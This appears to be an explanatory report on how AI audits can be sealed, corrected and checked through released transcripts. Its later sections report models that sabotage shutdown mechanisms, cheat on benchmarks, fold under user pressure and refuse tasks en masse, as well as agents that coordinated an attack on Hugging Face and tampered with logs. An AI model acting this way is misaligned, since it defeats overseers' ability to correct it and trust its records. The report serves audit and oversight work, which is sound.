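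Each task had 11 configurations, each consisting of a prompt and its settings but not the model. Some were neutral, while others suggested an answer, for example by describing the second diary day as a follow-up on which healthier foods might appear. Thomas and colleagues ran them on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between August 2025 and May 2026, though some models gave no usable answers.

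They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model. If H(m, c) is 1 when configuration c produces a hack on model m, and 0 when it does not, then

mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

"#" is the number of model-configuration pairs, and "next" is the next released model that gave usable answers with the same configuration. On the diary task, for example, GPT 5.4 chose the later day 56 times out of 100 with the plainest prompt. The next model, Grok 4.20, chose it 48 times, so this hack counts as mitigated.

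In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, a mitigation rate of 73.9% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%). In the diary task, 32 of 44 failed, or 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%). The rate stayed at 60% or more when the researchers assumed a cheat would choose the configuration with the highest result on the current model, or the one that had worked most often on all models so far. It was at least 50% for each company's models taken separately, though some of those groups were very small.

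Thomas and colleagues also followed their own method, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had produced hacks on GPT 5.4, the previous model, failed on Grok 4.20.

This agrees with the earlier results but adds little precision. The 95% interval for 6 out of 7 runs from about 49% to 97%, and it is calculated as if the seven were independent, although all of them depend on the same new model. GPT 5.4 was also missing from the registration's list of pilot models because OpenAI had released it only shortly before. The omission makes little difference, because five out of five hacks would have failed with GPT 5.3 Chat, the previous model, as the starting point.

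### How much of the mitigation is chance

A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. If models had chosen the diary days by tossing coins, many configurations would have "hacked" one model by luck, and about 69% of those would have failed on the next model. The observed failure rate was close to this, at 72.7%.

A coin-flip comparison ignores what models know about calories, so the results themselves provide a better one. In the published table for the diary task, a configuration that had just produced a hack did so again on the next model in 12 of 44 cases (27%), compared with 31 of 129 cases (24%) for a configuration that had not. Knowing that a configuration had worked once would therefore have been almost no help to a cheat in predicting whether it would work again.

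Two of the configurations used the same prompt at temperature zero and differed only in top-p, which restricts a model to its more likely words and should make no difference at that temperature. Eight models reached 53% with at least one of these configurations, but only four did so with both. Small variations were enough to create or remove a hack in the same model.

Thomas and colleagues varied the threshold for a hack and found that mitigation remained high unless the threshold was very low. Chance alone would produce the same pattern, because a result that exceeds a high threshold by luck will rarely do so again. The counts below for the diary task are from their published results.

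| Threshold for a hack | Hacks | Failed on next model | Mitigation rate | Rate for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 86 | 35 | 41% | 54% |
| 53% (registered) | 44 | 32 | 73% | 69% |
| 55% | 19 | 16 | 84% | 82% |
| 59% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 96% |

With 100 answers, 59% is the lowest result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If every answer had been a fair coin flip, about eight of the 184 usable results would have reached 59%. Two did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The diary task therefore involved very little p-hacking in the ordinary sense of searching until a result becomes significant.

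The review task is more informative, because its hacks did carry over to the next model to some extent. A configuration produced a hack on the next model in 6 of 23 cases (26%) if it had produced one on the previous model, and in 16 of 163 cases (10%) if it had not. If results on successive models had been unrelated, about 88% of hacks would have failed on the next model, but 74% did.

Some of these effects were also too large to be luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the 100 reviews as AI when it read them one at a time, but 13 when it read them ten at a time. New reviews from 2020 would probably not have exposed this, because the model would have made the same kind of mistake on them. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled none as AI in batches of ten, so the method would have stopped that hack.

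A hack can thus fail on the next model for two reasons. If it was luck, new data from the same model would usually expose it too, without waiting for the next one. If the configuration exploits a quirk of one model, only testing on a different model will expose it. The mitigation rate combines these cases. The researchers could have separated them by rerunning each hacked configuration on the same model with new diary pairs from the full dataset of 9,161.

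They did make a same-model comparison for real effects. They resampled the diary pairs so that the later day was lower in 55% to 95% of them, then compared how often the next model and the original model detected the effect again. The two models' confidence intervals overlapped at every effect strength, so waiting for the next model caused no detectable loss of sensitivity. But this comparison cannot show how many false effects would have disappeared without a new model.

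Committing in advance is worthwhile whether or not the earlier hacks still work on newer models. Four of the six models released after the registration allowed at least one hack. Grok 4.20 stopped six of the seven earlier hacks, but it reached 58% on the diary task with two other configurations. A researcher who had waited for Grok 4.20 without registering anything could have searched again and reported one of those configurations.

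A researcher could still register many plans privately and publish only the one that works. In the diary task, about a quarter of configurations crossed the threshold on any given model. If 11 plans each had an independent 25% chance of crossing it, at least one would do so 96% of the time. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration, and that registries can block near-duplicates or make plans public after a delay.

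### When an audit could use this method

These experiments use a language model as an instrument to reach conclusions about reviews or diets, whereas an audit usually studies the model itself. If an auditor develops a plan on one model and runs it only on the next, the result describes the next model and doesn't test the claim about the first. To test a claim about a particular model, such as one a hospital has already bought, the auditor can register the plan and then test that model on scenarios that nobody has run yet.

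Even in an audit of one named model, however, the judge is a measuring instrument. The auditor could collect the transcripts, register the judging rule, and apply it with the first eligible judge model released afterwards. This would prevent the auditor from choosing a judge because it gave a convenient rate. To prevent the choice of convenient scenarios as well, the auditor would need to register the scenarios separately, before collecting the transcripts. For someone who registered the judging rule on a random day in the period studied, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

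A new judge might also be much stricter or more lenient than the one the auditor used during development, as the Stuttgart experiment suggests. To guard against this, the auditor could accept only judges that agree closely enough with human labels, for example on 100 transcripts from outside the audit. Thomas and colleagues allow such checks if the plan specifies them. Without a standard set in advance, the auditor could keep rejecting judges until one gave the preferred rate.

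The full method suits claims about models in general, such as "chat models mislead users", because the next model is a fair test of them. It also suits evaluators who test every new release. A government institute, for example, could develop its scenarios on current models and register the plan before it gets access to the next one. The new model would be both the first eligible model and the subject of the claim, so the institute could report a result about a named model and still have the method's protection.

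## How audit plans are sealed, amended and departed from

A preregistration helps an outsider only if it is clear that the auditor wrote it before collecting the data and has not changed it since. Auditors can establish both by sealing the plan. For the shopping audit, this would take five steps:

1. The auditor writes the plan and saves it as a file, together with the 50 scenarios and the judging rule.
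2. The auditor computes the file's hash, usually with a method called SHA-256, which gives a 64-character code.
3. The auditor deposits the plan, or only its hash, with somebody else who records the date.
4. The auditor runs the panel, keeping the date and time of every transcript.
5. On publication, the auditor releases the plan. A reader recomputes the hash, compares it with the deposited one, and checks that the deposit is older than the first transcript.

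Some auditors publish a hash of the plan instead of depositing it. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so it can show that two copies are identical but not when they were written. An auditor who rewrote the plan in July, after seeing the results, could date it 1 June and compute a valid hash.

Many researchers rely on the date of a commit in Git, the program most of them use to track versions of their code. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files and the date, so changing either one changes the identifier. But the date comes from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can set its clock to any day. Someone who controls the repository can also replace its whole history. A commit becomes good evidence once an outsider holds a dated copy of its identifier.

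An auditor can get an outside date in several ways. A registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) stores the plan and records when it arrived. A timestamping authority receives only the hash and returns a signed statement of the hash and the time, in the standard RFC 3161 format. OpenTimestamps, a free service, anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, which no single party controls. Depositing only a hash keeps the scenarios secret until the audit is over, which is useful if a developer might train on them.

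A date recorded by an outside party shows that the plan existed by then. The reader also has to know that the transcripts came later, but the auditor usually supplies their dates.

### Fifteen plans with a table of hashes

*ContextEcho* published 15 plan documents with a SHA-256 hash for each. On the redacted copies for reviewers, the standard checking command marks nine files "OK" and six "FAILED". The six fail only because the researchers replaced the author line with a placeholder, while the hashes belong to the originals, all 15 of which pass. But a reviewer who has only the redacted copies cannot tell whether a file failed because a name was removed or because a hypothesis was changed. Researchers who need anonymity could avoid this problem by keeping the author line in a separate file.

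The researchers acknowledge that their hashes show only that the documents are intact. The evidence for timing is the dates written in the plans. Thirteen plans carry lock dates from 23 to 29 April 2026, and the other two are unsigned drafts.

These dates don't fit all of the data. The researchers say they fixed the main plan before collecting data for their 23-model comparison, but they list collection dates of 11 to 22 April for the four Anthropic models, before the earliest lock date. They list 28 April to 3 May for the other 19. They may have followed the plan before formally locking it. The early data also belong to an analysis of how a model's persona changes over one long session, and the researchers say they did not separately preregister that analysis. Either way, readers have no evidence that the plan came first for the four Anthropic models. They can't check the order from the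 released files, because the individual responses from April and May have no timestamps.

### A seal that determines the random assignment

A stronger method makes the experiment depend on something that did not exist when the researcher sealed the plan. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, tested whether two OpenAI models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when they receive it as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. The experiment had 16 blocks of two slots each. One random bit per block decided which slot received the instructions, and the other received the prose.

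Panossian finished the plan on 4 August 2026 and sealed it with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. The random bits came from NIST's public beacon, which publishes a signed random number every minute. The plan specified a number that the beacon would publish about two hours later, and the assignment followed from

assignment = first 16 bits of SHA-256(fixed label + hash of the sealed plan + beacon number).

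Nobody could have known the assignment when the plan was sealed, because the beacon number did not exist yet. The assignment also depends on the plan's hash, so if Panossian had edited one word afterwards, the formula would have had only a 1 in 65,536 chance of giving the assignment used in the experiment. The rules allowed no second draw, and the study would have stopped if the attempt to fetch the number had failed.

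An auditor could borrow this method by writing 500 shopping scenarios and letting the beacon choose the 50 to run. Published transcripts covering exactly those 50 would be good evidence that the auditor made the selection after sealing the plan, though the auditor could still have practiced on all 500 beforehand.

The study's hypothesis clearly failed, meeting 19 of 108 criteria. Panossian left the sealed text unaltered, including three statements that events had made false, and put the corrections beside it.

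Panossian's handling of one fault is more debatable. In the second of the study's two stages, three program runs stalled when a local check of the timestamp files timed out, and Panossian repeated them. Under the sealed rules, a breach of the single-attempt requirement makes a stage invalid, with no scientific conclusion. The software marked the stage "INVALID", but Panossian reports it as valid but not supporting the hypothesis, arguing that the timeout did not affect any data. That argument is reasonable, and the hypothesis has no support under either label, but the change still departs from the sealed rule. Readers can judge it for themselves because Panossian published the rule and the software's original label.

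Xu and Chen (2026) treated a procedural lapse more strictly in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, which reports four preregistered studies of whether automated changes to a harness improve a model's answers. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the token limits and the program that reads its answers. Xu and Chen published the hashes and times of their plans, and registered the fourth with the OSF. In the fourth study, they failed to commit a set of "render hashes", presumably fingerprints of the prompts as the models received them, before the first call of the replication stage. They logged this as deviation D001 and downgraded all of that study's results from confirmatory to descriptive. The lapse may not have changed any number, but without those hashes readers had less reason to believe that the inputs were fixed in advance.

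### An audit that recorded its own faults

The most detailed account of a plan going wrong comes from Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*. They set out to test whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They took 200 questions from each and edited them in different ways. Some edits changed only the format or wording, which should barely affect a model's score. Others changed the substance, for example by turning a toxic sentence into a harmless one. They then calculated

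ratio = average change from edits of substance / the larger of the average changes from format edits and wording edits,

with a minimum of 0.01 in the denominator. A high ratio means that scores respond more to substance than to phrasing. They ran the test on two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave ten combinations of model and benchmark.

Faults in their own code would have changed the main findings. Li and colleagues sort them into five kinds.

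| Failure | What happened | What a reader would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the scorer | A change to the answer labels went into a field that the scoring program did not read, so 100% of these edits to two benchmarks did nothing | A model that seems indifferent to format |
| Faulty answer extraction | A pattern-matching program could read only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong | Changes in the program's success rate, presented as changes in the model |
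| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's own method | Three separate faults, described below | Scores of 99% and 100% |
| Error bars that ignore pairing | The program resampled original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with an original | An interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5 |
| A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark | In BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model gives the same answer when the demographic group changes, so fairness lowers the ratio | A ratio of zero, from either a fair model or a useless test |

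The scoring faults were the most misleading. CrowS-Pairs contrasts a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and the code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. Mistral's score of 99% looked like near-perfect fairness, but it meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. On TruthfulQA, the code listed the correct answers first, which rewards any model that favours the first option. Qwen scored 100% on an early run.

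The third scoring fault affected ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text. The program requested each model's 50 most likely next words and looked for the two possible labels among them. Usually neither was there, so the program treated both as impossible and defaulted to the more common label. Format and wording edits then appeared to have no effect, while edits of substance appeared to change the score by 0.2. The formula above gives a spurious ratio of 20 for these results.

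Li and colleagues introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the edits that never reached the scorer, and noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual answers. The other six faults had been in the code from the start. The repaired code changed the verdict for seven of the ten combinations.

These are the faults one team found in one project, so they don't show how common such faults are. The evidence on error bars is weaker than the rest because it comes from a model the team later dropped and includes no before-and-after comparison on the same data.

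The team had written its plan on 19 April 2026 and amended it three days later. It then departed from the plan in several ways:

- **The dropped model.** The plan included a third model, Llama-3.1-8B. The team removed it after running it with the original code and before the repaired rerun. The paper attributes this to an "author decision" and gives no reason.
- **The cancelled human check.** The team had planned a human audit, which it needed to support the claim that the ratio measures sensitivity to what a benchmark is meant to test. It cancelled the audit and followed a fallback written into the plan, which was to rename the measure from "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdraw the claims that depended on the check.
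- **The late discoveries.** The team found the TruthfulQA ordering fault and the ToxiGen fault after fixing the plan, so it classed every later analysis as exploratory.

Cancelling the check damaged the paper's credibility less than dropping Llama did, because the team had decided the consequence beforehand. Readers cannot tell whether Llama's first results influenced the decision to drop it.

None of the ten combinations counted as confirmatory. Three were ineligible, three used an unvalidated scoring method, two failed numerical checks, and two were exploratory. No combination could have qualified, because a confirmatory result required six checks and the team had only proposed two of them. Li and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether the benchmarks are valid.

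One paper gives the identifier of the commit that holds its audit plan but withholds the repository during anonymous review. Until the repository is public, no outsider can confirm what the original plan contained, let alone when it was written.

### What a good deviation record contains

Li and colleagues propose eight fields for recording each fault. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* states in every dated amendment whether anyone had inspected the results before the decision was made. An entry for the shopping audit that combines the eight fields with this statement might look like this:

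| Field | Entry in the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | D1, scoring fault |
| Discovery | 9 June 2026, on reading 20 long transcripts labelled harmless |
| Departure from the plan | The judge should have read whole replies, but a script cut them off after 500 tokens |
| Origin | Introduced on 2 June while repairing another fault |
| Results affected | 84 transcripts, mostly from model D |
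| Results already seen? | Yes, a misleading rate of 11.8% |
| Repair and test | The script passes on full replies, and a test fails if any text is missing |
| Effect on the headline | From 118 misleading transcripts (11.8%) to 130 (13%) |
| Status | Fixed; both rates reported; planned analysis unchanged |

The change in the headline figure is especially important because it shows whether the auditor's corrections all push the result in one direction. Li and colleagues consider an entry unauditable if it omits this change or doesn't describe how the fault appeared in the reported numbers. Their own paper falls short of this standard because it describes the symptoms of the main faults but leaves most of the discovery dates and before-and-after figures to the unreleased files.

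*Certifying Compressed Language Models* shows how much a seemingly minor decision can affect an audit's result. The author audited published claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, and counted how many rested on too few test questions. The plan set a tolerance of two percentage points, and also called for using each claim's own tolerance "when it states one". At first, the author treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's tolerance. This raised the count from one claim to five. A further ruling reduced it to four, the published figure for ten days.

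On 31 July 2026 the author withdrew this reading because no source had stated a tolerance in advance, and the count returned to one of the 11 claims that could be assessed. Someone who saw only the final count would not know that an ambiguous phrase in the frozen plan had once raised it to five. The author appended the correction to the plan without changing the original wording, so readers can compare the two interpretations.

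### What no seal can show

A seal doesn't show what the auditor did before making it. The same author had already seen results for two pairs of models when writing the plan, disclosed this in the plan, and excluded the 99 affected comparisons from the headline figures. An auditor who did not disclose a similar pilot could produce an equally valid seal.

A seal also doesn't show how many other plans the auditor sealed. An auditor can register many plans and publish only the one that worked, and this is even easier with a timestamping service than with a registry, because the service accepts any number of hashes and never receives the contents. Panossian disclosed three abandoned attempts at sealing and an earlier, failed version of the study, but a reader could not have discovered them from the final seal alone.

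An auditor can follow a sealed plan exactly and still get a wrong answer from faulty software. Xu and Chen began their project after an automated search seemed to find a better harness for a small model trained on ageing research. The improvement held up on fresh questions, but later checks showed that the program had been sending the model the reference answer to each question, formatted as an earlier turn in the conversation. Testing on more questions could not expose the error because every call included the reference answer.

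In the first two of their preregistered studies, Xu and Chen inserted known faults into the software one at a time and tested whether the resulting distortion reappeared on fresh questions. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess, so in those cases a second run would have seemed to confirm a false result. Three checks had exposed the leaked answers in the original project: comparing the model with trivial baselines, reconciling prompt token counts, and inspecting the text the program sent to the model.

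## What released transcripts and audit rows let readers find

Xu and Chen found their leaked answers partly by reading the text their program had sent to the model. An outsider can check an audit the same way if the auditor releases the transcripts.

A label reduces a whole conversation to one word, so very different conversations can get the same label. Suppose the models in the shopping audit could also search the web. These five rows would all look ordinary in the data file.

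| What happened | Label in the row | What a reader finds in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Misread prompt | Harmless | The model discusses theft at the beach and never mentions water |
| Refusal | Harmless | The model declines to give any advice |
| Broken tool | Misleading | The search for the warranty returned an error, so the model guessed |
| Unintended route | Harmless | The model found the auditor's scenario online, with the right answer |
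| Wrong label | Misleading | The model warns clearly about water damage, and the judge missed it |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a serious fault in the institute's own tests. It covers 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models attempted 71 computer-security tasks ten times each. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, and these refusals counted as failures. The researchers noticed that the transcripts of these refusals ran to about 800 messages. Versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" made up 95% of the model's messages in them, mostly typed into the tool for submitting answers. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

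The same transcripts showed possible problems with the set-up. The researchers had set reasoning to "high", but two of the reasoning models hardly used it. Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and clearer instructions might have improved their scores.

Transcripts can also show that a test contained clues that it was a test. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks, in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that a model could have inferred from this path that it was being tested.

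### Why excerpts do not give a rate

One model in the UK study wrote a long letter beginning "My dearest friend" when it gave up on a task. The excerpt shows that this happened at least once, but readers can't tell from it how often. To find out, the institute had another language model label the messages from a set of tasks. It labeled about 30% of the first model's messages as emotional or idiomatic, though the researchers did not check the labels.

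A larger selection of transcripts can mislead in the same way. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts with extreme scores, error messages or suspiciously quick successes. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of faulty transcripts in such a sample is a poor guide to the share in the whole audit.

A reader who knows how the transcripts were selected can still estimate the overall rate. Suppose she reads all 130 flagged shopping transcripts and a random 87 of the 870 unflagged ones, and finds that 85 of the first group and 1 of the second are misleading. That is 40% of the 217 she read. But each unflagged transcript in her sample represents ten, so she estimates that 85 + 10 = 95 of the audit's 1,000 transcripts are misleading, or 9.5%. One more misleading transcript among the 87 would raise the estimate by a full percentage point, so she may want to read more of the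 unflagged ones.

### CAISI's review of its own transcripts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced models. In November 2025 it published a review of transcripts from its past tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. CAISI was looking for cheating, which Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the overview, define as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it. This counts as cheating whether or not the model knew that the evaluator would object.

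CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a search tool, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models reviewed each transcript. They also received the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. When a model flagged possible cheating, it gave its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

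CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a review process whose early versions deliberately flagged too much. Staff read the flagged passages and rewrote the rules where reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also struggled to tell whether a model had passed its task, and mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts. They became more reliable once CAISI gave them the score and the intended solution. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

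| Benchmark | Unintended route | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding published answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Consulting a later version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (exploiting a known flaw) | Causing the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

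These rates are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They are also averages across models whose rates differ. Of the four Cybench cases, three came from GPT-5 and one from o3, both OpenAI models. At a rate of 0.3%, someone spot-checking 100 random transcripts would have had a 74% chance of finding no cases.

CAISI's write-up gives no before-and-after scores, but readers can work some of them out. Each model attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, and o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without a real repair. Counting those five as failures would lower its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, the same change would lower the combined success rate of all models by 4.8 percentage points. These corrections may be too harsh, because a model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed, so only a rerun would give the right score. CAISI's *Background*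 describes a comparison of this kind by Scale AI, in which performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks.

Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench chart tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. Failed attempts don't affect a capability score, but someone auditing behaviour might be mainly interested in them.

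The review also exposed mistakes by CAISI. CAISI had never told models not to look up Cybench answers, and its CVE-Bench instructions prohibited research that it considered legitimate. It rewrote the rules and took its coding tests offline.

CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench, and learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they did not. When users discovered that models could find future fixes in a project's version history, they checked the public SWE-bench transcripts to see how far this had affected the leaderboard, which they could not have determined from the scores alone.

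### Sixty models under pressure

Parikh's *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) released enough material for readers to question the labels as well as the scores. It tested 60 models from 13 companies on what they do when a user keeps pushing. In one scene, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Each scene has four fixed user messages, and each model went through it twice. The main label is whether the model "held" its position or "folded", and 17 other codes describe how it did so.

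Parikh wrote the first version of the codebook, which defines the labels, after reading 40 transcripts. Six language models applied it to every transcript. He revised it once, where their labels showed that a definition was unclear, and then froze the second version. A transcript receives a label if at least three of the six models assign it, each with a supporting quotation.

On 198 transcripts that had not supplied examples for the codebook, each model's held-or-folded labels agreed closely with Parikh's own, at 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the 17 codes was lower, at 0.46 among three people who labelled the same 50 transcripts and 0.66 among the six models. The models were therefore more consistent than the people, though they could be consistently wrong. Parikh then settled the disagreements himself, which raised his agreement with the models'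 majority to 0.83. He acknowledges that this figure is partly circular, because at least three models had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks he accepted.

Newer and more capable models folded less often. The correlation between the folding rate and a public index of capability was −0.64 in the first three scenes and −0.69 in six more that Parikh preregistered as a replication. The folding rates, 22% and 34% of conversations, do not estimate how often models fold in daily use. Parikh chose the six later scenes because models disagreed on them, and discarded two candidates on which nearly all models held firm.

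The released transcripts are most useful where Parikh's rule for what counts as folding is debatable. In one scene, a user is leaving nursing school in the final semester to run an online shop and asks the model to be happy for them. Models folded in 83% of these conversations. In the example Parikh prints, the model warns the user twice, then apologises for dwelling on the risks. He counts this as folding because the model took back its warning, but he concedes that a reasonable person might do the same.

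A reader who disagrees can relabel the conversations. Parikh did this in an exploratory analysis and found that 87% of the folds in this scene only withdrew the warning, without endorsing the plan. If only endorsements counted as folds, the rate would drop from 83% to about 11%. The correlation with capability hardly changed when he applied this narrower rule to all scenes of this type. The claim that newer models fold less is therefore much more robust to the choice of rule than any single folding rate.

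Parikh also kept results that did not work out. He rejected a third version of the codebook because it raised agreement among the models but not between the models and people. Two of the six codes that differed reliably between companies in the first set of scenes did not do so in the second. Three other models could not reliably predict which codes human readers would agree on. The repository also contains an earlier preregistered test that the second set of scenes replaced. From these records, readers can see some of the alternatives he tried, which they could not learn from the final transcripts alone.

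### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 outsiders used released transcripts to challenge a widely reported claim about model behaviour. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had given models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Many people took this as a possible sign of a survival drive.

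A team at Google DeepMind reconstructed Palisade's test from the transcripts because Palisade had not yet shared its code. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several instructions and reported the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
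| Allowing shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The other 93% in the first row includes cases without sabotage, because the team counted any action except requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including saving answers or looking at files. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

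Gemini's written reasoning led the team to conclude that the instructions conflicted and that it was unclear to the model which took priority. Whenever Gemini didn't comply immediately after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the maths task or save its progress. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini.

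Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance in most cases but did not end it, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. In xAI's Grok 4, resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought survival behaviour and ambiguity were possible explanations but could not account for all of the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. The team took this as more evidence that small changes in instructions matter, but did not report any tests of Grok 4.

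A commenter on the post objected that obedience to a clear instruction does not show what the model would otherwise do, because a model may work out that staying on helps it finish almost any task but give more weight to an explicit order. One of the investigators replied that protecting the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the first is enough to explain the results. The commenter doubted the distinction, since a model that reasons this way about one task could do so about many.

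*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a later review of the evidence, accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations. It adds that most of the results for twelve other models in Palisade's study could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Google DeepMind's evidence is strong for the models and wording it tested. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. This evidence weakens the case for a survival drive in this test but doesn't overturn Palisade's original observation, as the Google DeepMind team accepts. Outsiders could use the transcripts to rebuild the test and find an idea to investigate, but they needed new runs to show that the wording mattered. A model's written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

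### Correcting the 13% for the judge's errors

For a simple rate like the one in the shopping audit, readers can often correct the claim without any new runs. Suppose that people label a sample of the 1,000 transcripts and find that the judge catches 90% of the misleading ones and clears 95% of the others. If the true rate is t, the judge will flag

0.90 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

of all transcripts. The first part is the misleading transcripts it catches, and the second is its false alarms. The judge flagged 13%, so

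t = (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.85 ≈ 9.4%.

About 94 transcripts were therefore misleading. The judge flagged 85 of these and missed 9, and it also flagged 45 harmless ones. Epidemiologists use the same correction for errors in medical tests.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the 5% came from a sample of 100 harmless transcripts, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, and the corrected rate could be from 12.5% down to 2.5%. With 500 harmless transcripts, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to roughly 7% to 11%. Most of the effort in this method goes into labelling hundreds of conversations by hand. The error rates apply only to the judge release that people checked, because a later release may label conversations differently.

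The correction also changes the comparison between models. These are the invented counts from the start of the report, with 250 transcripts per model.

| Model | Flagged | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4% | Below zero |
| B | 20 | 8% | 3.5% |
| C | 40 | 16% | 12.9% |
| D | 60 | 24% | 22.4% |

Model A's corrected rate is below zero, which is impossible for a true rate, because the judge raised only ten flags. It would have raised 12 or 13 false alarms on average if the model had misled nobody, so the ten flags are no evidence that it misled anyone. Model D's rate is three times model B's before the correction and about six times after it.

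This assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model, which a reader should check with separate samples. Parikh did not correct his rates, and he warns that if the judge's errors vary by company, they could inflate the differences he found. He saw no sign of this in his 50 hand-labelled transcripts, but a sample that small could reveal only a large bias.

People should supply the reference labels, because a second AI judge may make the same mistakes as the first. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.356 among five AI judges and 0.357 among people, but only 0.207 between the AI judges and people. On a question with a checkable answer, the correlation between the judges and people was 0.418, much closer to the 0.474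 among people. Whether a shopper would be misled is a matter of judgement, so two AI judges could easily agree on 13% even if that figure is wrong.

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested whether models mistakenly include a user's passing remark in a text they were asked to edit. They checked many of the cases their scoring program flagged but did not measure how many it missed, so they call their results "detected" rates, which ranged from 7.7% to 66.7% across 20 models. They released every output with its label, so readers could look for the missed cases.

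### When there is too much to read

Many of the 6,390 transcripts in the UK study contained more than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over 4,000 hours to read them all, or about two years of full-time work.

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a harder version of this problem. OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

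The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt also complained that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. The investigators' findings are still the best independent account of the incident, but events that a person confirmed in the original messages deserve more trust than claims about everything the agents did.

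Greenblatt also reports that the agents under investigation had tried to tamper with logs. A transcript is good evidence only if the model could not alter it, so auditors should record runs on a system the model cannot reach. Hashing the file afterwards would not reveal tampering, because the hash would match the altered version.

Dubois and colleagues warn that AI readers may start doing the task in the transcript instead of assessing it, overlook things in long transcripts, or report something that is not there. Requiring a quotation or message number makes false reports easy to catch. Finding missed cases takes more effort, because a person also has to read a sample of the transcripts the AI reader did not flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend that this person not know what the AI reader decided, and that auditors repeat the checks whenever they change the model. The instructions can also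 distort the results. Parikh's coding models avoided certain codes after reading notes that people had disagreed about them, so he removed the notes.

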